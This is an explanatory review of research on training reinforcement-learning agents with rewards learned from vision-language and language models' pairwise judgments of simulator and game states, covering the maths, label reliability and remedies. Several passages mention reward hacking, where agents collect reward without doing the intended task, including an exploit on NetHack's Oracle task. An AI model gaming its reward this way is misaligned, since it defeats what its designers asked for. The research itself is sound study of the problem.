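# Reliability of a language model's pairwise judgments of game and simulator states as training labels

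## How a comparison of two states becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some world, usually a game or a simulator, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Deciding how to compute the reward is one of the harder parts. One recent approach uses a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that takes images as well as text as input. The VLM receives two images from the simulator and picks the one closer to a stated goal. A smaller network learns from many such choices to compute a reward, and the agent trains on that reward. Researchers disagree about how much to trust the VLM's choices.

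At any moment the world is in a state, such as the positions of a robot's arm and the drawer in front of it. The agent gets an observation of that state, which might be a full list of coordinates or only a camera image. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. After the action, the world moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward r, which is its only source of information about the task. The agent tries to maximise the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one.

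### Why rewards are hard to write

The simplest reward gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else. This sparse reward is easy to write but hard to learn from, because every attempt gets the same total, however close it comes, until the agent reaches the goal by chance. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained simulated robots this way. The runs that reached the goal by chance soon learned the best policy, but many others never reached it and made no progress.

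A dense reward helps by giving credit for partial progress, but someone has to express the task as a formula. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) prints the formulas it used for comparison. For carrying a glass of water to a mark, the reward is minus the distance to the mark, minus ten times the fraction of the water spilled. For getting a ball into a goal, the formula includes 3 points for gripping the ball, 6.5 for having it in place and 10 for success. The tasks themselves don't determine these weights. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar et al., 2025) points out that in robotics even a small design error can produce reward hacking, where the agent collects reward without doing what the designer wanted. For some tasks, it is unclear how to begin writing a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling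 an egg.

Five simulated worlds turn up again and again in this research, and the trouble with rewards looks a little different in each.

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game, drawn in text characters, in which the player must fetch an amulet from more than 50 levels down and escape with it. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli et al., 2020), which introduced the game as a research platform, notes that expert players can win while keeping their score as low as possible, so the score is only a rough measure of how well someone plays.

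Minecraft, the building and survival game, has no score to maximise. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines thousands of Minecraft tasks in plain English, from milking a cow to building a haunted house, but provides dense rewards for only a small subset because each one took so much work to write.

*Meta-World* (2019) is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pushing a ball into a goal. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the history of *Meta-World*'s dense rewards. The designers wrote one reward for picking up and placing an object, then adapted it to the other tasks. A new set of rewards later overwrote the old one, without documentation. People who knew the tasks well wrote both sets, but on the pick-and-place task the old reward peaked at around 1,200 per step and the new one at 10. PaCo, an algorithm that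 learns several tasks at once, succeeded 26.2% of the time on a set of ten tasks with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new.

*SoftGym* (2020) simulates rope, cloth and water. The state of a half-folded cloth has no single measurement like the number of centimetres a drawer is open. Franka Kitchen, from *Relay Policy Learning* (Gupta, Kumar and Lynch, 2019), places a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. The task might be opening the microwave or flipping a light switch, and most of the objects in view have nothing to do with it.

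### From human raters to models

People can often recognise good behaviour even when they can't write a formula for it, and Christiano and colleagues built their 2017 method on this. They showed contractors two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds. A second network fitted a reward to the answers collected so far, while the agent continued training on that reward. Akrour and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues had both published versions of the idea in 2012, but for much simpler tasks. In the 2017 experiments, the raters judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its world, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

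That requires little work per task, but people still have to do it. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with a language model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. NetHack prints a short message on about 10% to 20% of its screens, such as a report that a monster has died, and Llama 2 compared these messages in pairs. The method assumed that judging events in a game is easier than playing it. A language model may be unable to steer a hero through a dungeon but still correctly judge that finding a key helps someone who wants to open a locked door.

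Few simulators describe their states in text as NetHack does. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) therefore gave a VLM images instead. They used Gemini-Pro for six of their seven tasks and GPT-4V for folding cloth, where Gemini-Pro did poorly. Most later work starts from their procedure, so the steps are given below in order, with the numbers they used for Meta-World.

1. The agent starts with a random policy and acts. The program saves a picture at every step.
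2. Every 4,000 steps, the program draws 40 pairs of saved pictures at random.
3. The VLM receives each pair together with the goal in a few words, such as "to open the drawer". A first prompt asks for a description of each picture and of any difference between them that bears on the goal.
4. A second prompt contains that description and the question "Is the goal better achieved in Image 1 or Image 2?" The VLM must reply 0 for the first, 1 for the second, or -1 if it is unsure or there is no difference.
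5. The program stores each 0 or 1 as a label and leaves the pairs marked -1 out of training.
6. The reward model, a small image network, trains on the labels. The program then uses it to recompute the reward of everything in the agent's memory, and the agent goes on learning from the new rewards.

The cycle then repeats, up to 20,000 comparisons in total. It has to repeat because a better agent reaches new states, and a reward model trained only on closed drawers has little basis for scoring open ones.

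Other studies vary the details. Müller and Kudenko use small open models, combine the two prompts into one and ask about 20 pairs at a time. Klissarov and colleagues collect all their labels in advance from recorded games and do not update the reward model afterwards. Chen and colleagues train a second network alongside the first to compare the current picture with one from 16 steps earlier.

Chen and colleagues estimate that using a trained comparison network as the reward model, instead of asking the VLM at every step, cuts the number of VLM queries during the agent's training by a factor of about 20. Agents that learned from the network also beat agents that learned from the VLM's direct answers when Phi-3.5-Vision, a small model from 2024, supplied the labels. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the network smoothing out noise in individual judgments, which seems right. But averaging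 over many labels removes only random errors, so the network still learns any mistake the VLM makes consistently.

Wang and colleagues simplified their Meta-World images by making the robot arm transparent, starting the gripper close to the object and moving the camera so that the object sat near the centre. Müller and Kudenko removed the coloured balls that mark the gripper and the target. These changes are sensible in a simulator, but the reliability figures from these experiments apply to simplified images. A single image, simplified or not, also doesn't show how an attempt reached that state. Singh and colleagues give the example of two attempts that end in the same position, one by a direct path and the other after a long detour, which cannot be told apart from the final image.

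### From labels to scores

A label only ranks two states. The agent needs a number for each state it visits. The bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores that the reward model gives to states A and B. The probability that the annotator (the person or model supplying the labels) prefers A is then

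P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Only the gap matters here too, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Because the scores have no natural zero, Christiano and colleagues rescale them to an average of zero before the agent uses them.

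Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single pair is

loss = −ln P(A preferred to B) if the label is A, and −ln P(B preferred to A) if the label is B

and the reward model's parameters move in whatever direction lowers the average over all the stored pairs.

Suppose the reward model currently gives a half-open drawer a score of 1.2 and a closed drawer 0.4. Then exp(1.2) is 3.32 and exp(0.4) is 1.49, so the predicted probability that the VLM prefers the half-open drawer is 3.32 / 4.81, or 0.69. If the VLM does pick the half-open drawer, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If it picks the closed drawer, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and training narrows the gap. The slope of the loss against the gap has a magnitude of 0.69 when the label disagrees with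 the reward model's prediction and 0.31 when it agrees, so a disagreeing label changes the scores more. This is desirable when the label is right and the reward model is mistaken. But the loss contains no term for whether the label is true, so a reversed label has the same strong effect, and enough of them will close the gap or reverse it.

The formula can be adjusted to allow for unreliable judgments. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a human rater answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability can never rise above 95%, however far apart the scores are. Wang and colleagues keep every score between −1 and 1 (the 1.2 in the example would be out of range), which limits the gap to 2 and the probability to 88%. They discard answers of "no preference", while Klissarov and colleagues use them to pull the two scores together.

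### What it means for a label to be reliable

In a simulator, researchers can check a label against the ground-truth preference, which is the ordering of the two states by the simulator's own reward or by some measure of progress, such as how far a drawer has moved. This check is impossible in the settings where the method is most useful, because they have no such measure.

Accuracy is the share of labels that match the ground-truth preference, but it depends on how non-answers are counted. If a VLM gets 70 pairs right and 10 wrong, and answers "no preference" on the other 20, its accuracy is 70% if those 20 count as errors and 87.5% if they are excluded. Papers use different rules, so their accuracy figures can be far from comparable, even for the same task. Müller and Kudenko exclude such answers. Chen and colleagues in effect ask whether the second picture is better, and count "unsure"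 as a no. Since "no" is correct for half of their test pairs, a model that always answered "unsure" would score 50%.

The model abstains when it answers "no preference", "unsure" or something similar instead of choosing a state. An abstention, recorded as -1, is correct when both pictures show the same closed drawer, but when one shows a closed drawer and the other an open one, the model should have chosen one.

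Order consistency is the share of pairs for which the model picks the same state after the two images swap places. For example, a pair is consistent if the VLM picks the half-open drawer whether that picture comes first or second. Position bias is a tendency to pick the first or the second image regardless of what it shows, as when a model chooses the second picture in 90 of 100 randomly ordered pairs. Müller and Kudenko test for this bias by taking 100 pictures per task and showing the VLM every pair in both orders, for 10,000 comparisons in all. Each picture appears equally often in each position, so a model without the bias should choose the first and second images about equally often.

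Consistency can be measured without ground truth by swapping the two pictures, but it is not a reliable substitute for accuracy. On pairs where one state really is better, a model that is right in both orders must be consistent, but a consistent model isn't necessarily right. Suppose the VLM mistakes the cabinet's front panel for an open drawer, and so prefers the closed drawer whichever picture comes first. Its order consistency on that pair is perfect, but both its labels are wrong. Swapping reveals errors caused by the pictures' position, but not a misreading of the scene that occurs in both orders. At the other extreme, a model that always picks the second image has an order consistency of zero, but is right half the time over both orders.

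The ground truth is also open to dispute. Müller and Kudenko describe two states of a robot opening a door. In one, the door is further open but the gripper has lost the handle. In the other, the grip is firm but the door has moved less. They rank states by the object's position and use the gripper only to break ties, so the first state ranks higher. Someone who cared more about control would reverse the label. They add that a 2D image from a fixed camera may not contain the information needed to match the ground truth.

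Sometimes the simulator's reward may be flawed. In the Meta-World task of sweeping a cube into a hole, the built-in reward depends partly on grasping the cube, which sweeping does not require. Wang and colleagues found that agents trained on Gemini-Pro's labels did better on this task than agents trained on labels computed from that reward, and they suspect the grasping term is the reason. If so, some of the labels counted as errors in the accuracy figure for that task were better guidance than the labels computed from the reward.

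## The view that the labels are good enough to serve as the reward

Some researchers train the reward model on a language model's uncorrected labels and let the agent maximise the learned reward, though they don't claim that every label is right. Wang and colleagues consider the labels good enough because their vision-language model gave more correct than incorrect ones on all seven of their tasks. If the errors are random and affect fewer than half of the answers, the better state in a pair is still usually preferred, and a reward model trained on thousands of pairs can recover the right order.

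*Motif* assumed that judging a game is easier than playing it. Klissarov and colleagues credit Richard Sutton and John Schulman with the general principle that evaluating is often easier than generating. A player has to turn a plan into thousands of exact keystrokes or joint movements, while a judge mostly needs general knowledge of the sort language models pick up from text.

Another argument is that comparisons, unlike scores, don't require the model to use the same scale across thousands of separate queries. If a model scores a half-open drawer at 0.4 in one query and 0.6 in the next, the reward model receives contradictory data. When the model compares two states instead, its scale can stretch or shift between queries without changing its choice, because s(A) > s(B) implies a·s(A) + b > a·s(B) + b for any positive a.

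### Judging NetHack without playing it

To get a varied set of NetHack messages for Llama 2 to compare, Klissarov and colleagues trained a standard agent for a billion steps to maximise the game score. In ten separate runs, they recorded 100 games after every 100 million steps, which gave them both clumsy and competent play. They drew 500,000 pairs of messages from these recordings. They prompted Llama 2 to recall information about the game, analyse the two messages and then name the better one, or neither. They also instructed it to favour a high score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs".

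A small network then learned a score for each message from the labels. The agent doesn't receive this score directly. After rescaling the scores to an average of zero, Klissarov and colleagues compute

reward(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

where r(m) is the score of message m, N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared so far in the current game, and ε is the median score. The threshold ε removes the lower half of the scores, because Klissarov and colleagues expect an imperfect annotator to produce noise there. This also loses some information. Messages about kicking the pet kitten have some of the lowest scores of all, but the agent gets 0 for them, as it does for any message below the median.

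Dividing a message's score by the cube of its count means the agent gains little from repetition, such as opening the same door over and over. A message with a score of 1.6 gives a reward of 1.6 the first time, 0.2 the second and 0.06 the third.

An agent that trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than an agent that trained on the score itself. Adding the score to the reward raised the result further. The two agents played quite differently. The score-trained agent hurried down into the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous, while the agent with Llama 2's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. It also killed its own pet in about a third of games, against 99% for the score-trained agent, which earned points by doing so. On tasks that paid only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, an agent that trained on that payment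 alone never succeeded, but agents with Llama 2's labels did. (On another task, finding a character called the Oracle, the combined rewards led the agent to an exploit instead.)

This is the best-known result in favour of the labels, but the labels didn't produce it alone. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the count, the method failed. Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, which is sensible advice for a NetHack player, but this version of the task gave the agent no way to use such items, so it looped endlessly trying to interact with them. Llama 2's judgments were reasonable, but they were made without information about which actions were available. Judging is easier than acting partly because the judge can ignore such details, which is a drawback when the judgments serve as the reward.

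Klissarov and colleagues also tested the opposite case, keeping the count but giving every message a score of 1. This performed much worse than the full method, so the labels clearly contributed. Cutting the labeled pairs from 500,000 to about 100,000 reduced performance only slightly.

In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) tested a reward that used no language model and measured only how similar the words in a message were to the words in a description of the goal. It came close to Motif on the same kinds of task when given a count-based correction, but failed completely without it. Reaching the early levels of NetHack therefore seems to require little judgment beyond a rough sense of which words indicate progress.

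The language model was much more useful when the goal was harder to express as a set of words. Zheng and colleagues gave agents two opposite instructions, to collect gold without killing monsters and to kill monsters without collecting gold. The word-matching reward produced nearly identical agents, presumably because the two instructions use almost the same words. Agents trained with labels from Llama 3.1 followed their instructions.

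The model produced those labels, however, by marking single messages as helpful or unhelpful, not by comparing pairs. On the standard NetHack tasks, such labels worked as well as pairwise ones. This counts against the claim that comparing is easier than scoring, at least for short messages and a two-value scale. Zheng and colleagues suspect that rankings would help more later in the game, where the messages are more varied.

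In other respects, Zheng and colleagues' work strengthens the case for the labels. Motif's recordings came from agents that had trained on the game score, so the method needed a usable reward before it could produce one. Zheng and colleagues instead labelled messages from the agent's own games while it was learning. Their language model could typically label no more than 0.04% of the observations in the time available, yet their best version matched Motif on every task except the Oracle. They also re-ran Motif with the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference on the two tasks they tried. In 2023, by contrast, larger versions of Llama 2 had produced agents that were clearly better at reaching the third level.

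### Comparing pictures instead of scoring them

Motif never tested whether a model can judge from images. Wang and colleagues did this in 2024 on seven tasks:

- balancing a pole on a moving cart
- opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole, all in Meta-World
- folding a cloth, straightening a rope and carrying a glass of water, all in SoftGym

The experiment varied only the source of the reward, with the learning algorithm and its settings held fixed, and included five runs of each version. The agents received exact coordinates from the simulator, and only the reward model worked from images, so the experiment tests the reward rather than the agents' ability to see.

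One alternative was to ask the same VLM for a score between 0 and 1 and train a network to predict it. This did worse than comparisons on all seven tasks. In the drawer task, the network's output stayed at zero throughout a demonstration in which the drawer opened fully. Wang and colleagues think the VLM had scored most of the training images 0, so the network learned to predict 0 for everything. They also tried CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well an image matches a phrase such as "The drawer is opened", and BLIP-2, used in the same way. Both solved the pole-balancing task but did poorly on the others.

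The most informative comparison replaced the VLM's labels with ones computed from the simulator's reward and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. Training on the VLM's labels worked as well as or better than training on these ground-truth labels in six of the seven tasks. The exception was cloth folding, where GPT-4V's usage quota limited Wang and colleagues to 500 labels, compared with 12,000 for the rope task, so errors had less chance to cancel out.

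The labels from Gemini-Pro did better than the ground truth in the sweeping task, where the simulator's reward includes a term for grasping the cube. This term can rank a state with the cube in the gripper above one with the cube nearer the hole. Gemini-Pro's instruction mentioned only the distance between the cube and the hole, and the robot was invisible in the images, so the grip could not affect its choice.

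The labels could tie with the ground truth without being nearly all correct. When Wang and colleagues plotted the learned reward along expert demonstrations, it was noisy, with many dips on the way to the goal. It was highest when the task was furthest along for the drawer and the ball, but not for the sweeping task. The agents still learned, but their tasks were short and the gripper started close to the object, so an agent could probably get past a small dip in the reward by chance. In a longer task, it would have more places to get stuck.

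### Preferences against scores, code and embeddings

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compared more ways of getting a reward from a model. The experiments used a set of difficult web-page tasks, Wordle, NetHack and the three Meta-World tasks from Wang and colleagues. Llama 3 judged the text, and PaliGemma, a small VLM, judged the images. The agents received no reward from the environments. The results are averages over ten runs.

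The first reward came from preferences in the usual way. For the second, the model scored each observation from 0 to 5. For the third, it wrote a program to compute the reward. The fourth measured the similarity between the embeddings of an observation and the goal. An embedding is a model's internal numerical representation of text or images.

Only preferences worked in all four domains. Direct scores did almost as well on the web pages, where episodes are short, but fell well behind in NetHack. Similarity did worst. Reward programs could work well, but only with extra help. In Meta-World, programs that GPT-4o wrote from images succeeded 79% of the time when GPT-4o had seen an expert demonstration and 0% when it had not.

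In the same work, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues directly tested whether judging is easier than acting by having GPT-4o choose the actions itself. Its prompt included worked examples and several rounds of self-criticism. On the web pages, GPT-4o matched the agents trained on preferences, but it did worse in the other environments, even though those preferences came from smaller open models. Its successors act much more competently, so the size of this gap reflects 2024 models.

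In a further test, the model had to choose which of two observations would follow a given action, and it did fairly poorly. Apparently a model can recognise progress without a good understanding of how actions produce it.

The most interesting finding concerns the shape of the learned reward. The value of a state s under a policy is the return that the policy can expect from there,

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from s]

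so a state can have a high value long before any reward arrives. In a small maze with a locked door, picking up the key earns nothing by itself, but it raises the value because the goal is now within reach. The learned reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door. An agent that trained on this reward solved the maze in a fraction of the steps needed by one that was paid only at the goal.

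Across three domains, the learned reward correlated with the agents' value functions more strongly than the environment's own reward did, and the correlation rose as the agents improved. In Wordle, where Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues could program a nearly optimal player and estimate its values, the learned reward matched those values almost perfectly. This would explain why the labels can help so much. Suppose an agent needs a key that is 20 steps from the start to reach a goal that is 60 steps from the start. With a sparse reward, the agent has to reach the goal before it can learn anything about the key, and must then pass the credit back through 40 steps. With a reward that resembles the value function, the agent is rewarded at step 20, when it gets the key.

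An agent rewarded for the value of each state can keep earning reward by staying where the value is high. This is harmless when the task is to open a drawer and leave it open. In NetHack it is a serious problem, which Motif's count helps to solve. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues did without the count by showing the model two sequences of observations and asking it to avoid repetitive ones. This worked only if they collected the labels while the agent was learning and let the reward depend on past observations as well as the current one. Performance collapsed when they collected the labels in advance.

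The image results are also weaker than the overall comparison suggests. On the sweeping task, where Gemini-Pro's labels had beaten the ground truth, PaliGemma's labels produced a success rate of only 15%. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues then trained PaliGemma on image captions from GPT-4o, and about 100 captions were enough for a large improvement. With this extra training for Meta-World included, agents using the labels averaged 89.9 across the four domains, against 86.3 for rewards designed by people. The researchers don't take this as proof that model-made rewards are generally better, because an expert could always improve the human-designed ones.

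Their Meta-World prompt also asked separately whether each image satisfied the task, so the preference came from two answers rather than a side-by-side comparison. The image results therefore add little to the argument that comparing is easier than scoring.

### Labels for a real robot

A simulator can always supply some reward for comparison, but robot-assisted dressing has none, because there is no simple way to measure the state of a sleeve halfway up an arm. In *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the method of Wang and colleagues to recordings from an earlier study in which a robot dressed people. The 485 recordings contained 26,158 steps and included failures. GPT-4o compared 4,000 pairs of images from them. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and a new policy entirely on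 the recordings.

Venkataraman and colleagues tested the policy on three garments and two arms that did not appear in the recordings, and measured how much of the arm the sleeve covered. On a manikin's arm, their policy and one that only imitated the recordings both covered about 90%. On a robot arm, which has a very different shape and was in a different pose, their policy covered 83% and the imitation policy covered 32%. The imitation policy kept pushing forward when it should have followed the forearm, and the sleeve caught.

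This is good evidence that a learned reward can be useful outside a simulator. It is weaker evidence that the labels are accurate, because the two policies differ in more than the labels. One is trained to maximise a reward and the other to copy the behaviour in its data, including failures. GPT-4o also sometimes missed that the robot was still holding the garment and concluded that the person was already dressed, and in some images it reported a hanger that wasn't there. Its answers were noisy for images taken close together in time, so Venkataraman and colleagues compared only images separated by a minimum number of steps. That improves the labels, but it also removes some of the hardest pairs before labelling.

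Their simulator experiments include a control that the dressing test lacked, in which a constant replaces the learned reward and so gives no information about the task. The table gives success rates for opening the drawer, using labels that Gemini 1.0 Pro had produced for the original experiments.

| Source of the recordings | Simulator's true reward | Reward from VLM labels | Same reward for every step | Imitation |
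|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 99% | 91% | 19% | 4% |
| Partly trained agent | 95% | 85% | 84% | 88% |
| Fully trained agent | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

A high success rate is evidence of good labels only where a bad reward would have led to failure. With random recordings, the labels are clearly informative, raising success from 19% to 91%, close to the result with the true reward. In the other two rows they make almost no difference. The learning algorithm stays close to actions in the recordings, so if most of these are good, it does well whatever the reward. When Venkataraman and colleagues reversed three-quarters of a set of ground-truth labels, the agent that learned from the expert recordings still opened the drawer 92% of the time.

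### Results with newer models

The models in these experiments are old, and work from 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether better ones produce labels good enough to serve as the reward. Chen and colleagues still compare single images because they consider VLMs less reliable with several images or video in complex scenes. Müller and Kudenko added a task description to their prompt for Franka Kitchen to get more accurate labels.

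In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) report the most direct retest. They ran Wang and colleagues' procedure on three Meta-World tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model they chose for its balance of performance and cost. The oracle in the table is a reference agent that does not rely on the VLM. Each figure is an average over five runs, given with its standard error.

| Task | Reward from GPT-5.6 Luna's labels | Oracle |
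|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 92% ± 4.9 | 86% ± 10.4 |
| Closing a door | 39% ± 16.2 | 100% ± 0 |
| Pressing a button | 28% ± 12.3 | 88% ± 8.0 |

The drawer result confirms the one from 2024. The door and button results fall far short of the oracle's, although both tasks look simple. The small number of labels may be part of the reason. Katkuri and colleagues asked about only 728 pairs in each run, against a maximum of 20,000 in the original experiments, and they turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. But the same number of labels was enough for the drawer, so the door and the button must be harder, either for the VLM to judge or for the agent to learn from a noisy reward. We can't tell which from the success rates alone. Asking the model to rank three to five images at once raised the best results to 54% for the door and 45% for the button, a small gain compared with the variation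 between runs.

Katkuri and colleagues chose these tasks after trying various tasks and camera positions until they found ones that worked. They report that the VLMs were sensitive to changes in the view and struggled with grasping. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, produced no successful policy when they tried it on the task of moving the robot's hand to a target.

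## The view that the labels must be filtered, repaired or asked for in another form

Other researchers accept that a reward can come from a model's judgments, but don't think the raw labels are good enough to train on. Some labels are wrong because the model misreads the scene. Others are close to arbitrary because the model picks one state even when the two don't differ in any way that clearly matters to the goal. Arbitrary labels are especially common early in training, when the agent can do almost nothing.

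### Pairs of failures

Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, call this problem "query ambiguity". In their example, a robot arm has to press a button. In one attempt the arm drifts upwards with large movements, and in another it moves back and to the left with small ones. The first ends nearer the button, the second is smoother, and neither presses it. The simulator's total reward is nearly always slightly higher for one attempt, which settles the comparison, but a language model has to judge without those totals.

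To measure the damage, Tu and colleagues replaced the ground-truth labels in PEBBLE, a widely used 2021 method for learning from preferences, with answers from GPT-4o-mini. The model read each attempt as a list of coordinates for the gripper, the object and the target, so misread images can't explain its errors. On the button task, its labels matched the ground truth only 58.2% of the time, and the agent performed poorly throughout. Poor labels produce a poor reward, and an agent that learns from it keeps producing attempts that are hard to rank, which leads to more poor labels.

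Their first remedy is to query GPT-4o-mini twice about each pair, with the order swapped the second time, and keep the label only if it picks the same attempt both times. This raised the accuracy to 64.8%, but the agent still didn't learn to press the button.

In the second remedy, GPT-4o-mini chooses the better of two attempts and is then prompted to write an even better one, as a list of coordinates starting from the same state. A program checks the list's length and format, then stores the imagined attempt as preferred to the real one, without another judgment. The imagined attempt doesn't have to be physically possible, and could take the gripper straight through a cabinet, because the agent never copies it and the reward model scores each state separately. The imagined attempt presumably helps because it contains states near the goal, which the agent has not yet reached.

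With both remedies, accuracy on the button task rose to 72.3%. The second remedy, the imagined attempts, improved the reward, which improved the agent, and the better agent produced pairs that were easier to tell apart. It did not improve GPT-4o-mini's judgment, because Tu and colleagues changed neither the model nor the comparison prompt. Accuracy measured during a training run therefore depends on the agent as well as the annotator.

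Tu and colleagues tested the full method on eight Meta-World tasks with 2,000 queries each. It did about as well as PEBBLE with ground-truth labels, though it learned more slowly on some tasks. They report accuracy for four of the tasks, where it ranged from 65% to 72% with the double check and from 60% to 66% without it. The double check discarded 34% to 38% of the pairs. Removing the imagined attempts hurt performance most. Agents that trained only on imagined attempts improved quickly at first but often became unstable later.

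These results give some support to both sides. The raw labels failed, as the critics say. But in the version that worked, about three in ten labels still disagreed with the ground truth, so the agent didn't need clean labels once the data also included clear examples of success. Using a larger model also improved accuracy on the drawer task, from 73.9% with GPT-4o-mini to 80.1% with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o cost about 20 times as much per query and its double check still rejected about a third of the pairs.

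The imagined attempts are hard to transfer to images. A language model can write plausible coordinates for a gripper moving towards a button, but a method that works from images would need to generate a realistic image of each step. Tu and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Sending doubtful pairs to a better judge

A double check discards doubtful pairs, although these may be the most useful ones for training the reward model. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) sends some of them to a person instead.

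Their first round of labels comes from LIV, a 2023 embedding model for robotics. For each picture in a clip of 50 steps, LIV measures the similarity between the picture and a description of the task. The clip with the higher total gets the label. A filter then compares this label with the reward model's own prediction. The measure of disagreement is

D = −ln P(label)

where P(label) is the probability that the reward model currently gives to that label. This is the same quantity as the cross-entropy loss for a single pair. The filter relies on a known habit of neural networks, which tend to fit correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. A label that the reward model still finds very unlikely after some training is therefore suspect. The program handles each label according to its disagreement:

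- If D is below a lower threshold, it keeps the label.
- If D is above an upper threshold, it reverses the label.
- If D falls in between, it may send the pair to a person, as far as the budget allows.

The lower threshold changes during training according to

lower threshold = −ln ρ + αρ + βs

where ρ is the largest loss among the labels kept in the previous round, s is the standard deviation of D, and α is a constant. The multiplier β shrinks over time, which makes the filter stricter. Suppose ρ is 0.3, s is 0.5 and α is 0.5. With β at 3, the threshold is 2.85, so the filter accepts any label to which the reward model gives a probability of at least 6%. Once β has fallen to 1, the threshold is 1.85 and the label needs a probability of at least 16%.

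The human labels also improve LIV itself. Ghosh and colleagues freeze the original model and add a small trainable layer to each of its text and image halves. They train these layers on the human labels and on a second task, predicting the robot's action from the images before and after it. This task needs no labels, and it keeps LIV useful as the agent reaches states the human labels never covered. Without it, the agent's success rate rose at first and then fell.

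On five Meta-World tasks, this method matched PEBBLE with half as many human labels, 1,000 instead of 2,000. It needed only 500 when it started with a version of LIV already adapted to a related task. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, covers eight tasks and calls the trusted judge an oracle, which can be a person or a large VLM. This version halved the oracle feedback needed on most tasks and cut it by 80% on opening a drawer. After adaptation on opening a door, it matched PEBBLE on the drawer task with 2,500 queries instead of 25,000. Its upper threshold is 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, so the program reverses a label only if the reward model gives that label a probability below 0.1%.

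In 2025, Ghosh and colleagues also tried the filter without human labels, and it brought no significant improvement. The reward model had been trained on LIV's mistakes and so tended to agree with them. A filter of this kind can remove scattered errors because the correct labels outnumber them. If the errors follow a pattern, the reward model learns the pattern, and the filter then rejects the labels that contradict it. Correcting these errors requires independent information about which labels are right.

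These experiments are not evidence against pairwise labels from a VLM, because LIV doesn't compare two images. It scores each image by its similarity to a phrase, a method that had already done poorly with CLIP. In 2026, Ghosh and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle and described the labels from such models as accurate. Their method used 10,000 VLM queries and did at least as well as that of Wang and colleagues, which used 20,000. Each VLM query takes about five seconds, while LIV takes less than a hundredth of a second. The main benefit of the filter is that it reduces the number of slow VLM queries by saving them for hard cases.

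### Giving the model more to look at

Some errors come from missing information, such as the path a robot took to its final position. Singh and colleagues add that path to the final image. Their program records the position of the robot's hand throughout an attempt, projects it onto the camera's view and draws it as a line that darkens from bright yellow at the start. GPT-4o then compares two of these images, using the two prompts that Wang and colleagues used.

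For attempts with nearly identical final states, the sketches raised accuracy from 68% to 84%, with "no preference" answers excluded. The ground truth in this test was the reward over the whole attempt, which can't be fully inferred from the last frame. The gain shows that some apparent noise came from asking GPT-4o to judge a whole attempt by its last frame, but not that GPT-4o became better at reading a scene. A sketch would presumably help much less where the label concerns only how far open the drawer is now.

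Singh and colleagues also change the reward model's loss:

loss = preference loss − λ × (average total of learned rewards along the agent's current attempts)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. They intend this term to tie the reward to what the agent can actually do and to discourage high rewards for unsuccessful behaviour. But the formula doesn't obviously have that effect. It lowers the loss whenever the reward model gives higher scores to the agent's current behaviour, whether that behaviour is good or bad. This may stabilise learning if the agent is already roughly on course. If the agent has found a way to exploit a wrong label, the same term would raise the score of the exploit.

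When Singh and colleagues tested the extra term alone, it made learning more stable and raised returns by 20% to 30% on locomotion tasks. But the labels in that test came from the simulator's true reward, so the results are weak evidence of whether the term can compensate for a VLM's errors. Adding both the sketches and the extra term raised success on the drawer, soccer and sweeping tasks from below 50% to between 70% and 80%, but we can't tell how much each contributed. These tasks were harder than Wang and colleagues' versions because the arm started in a random position and was sometimes out of view.

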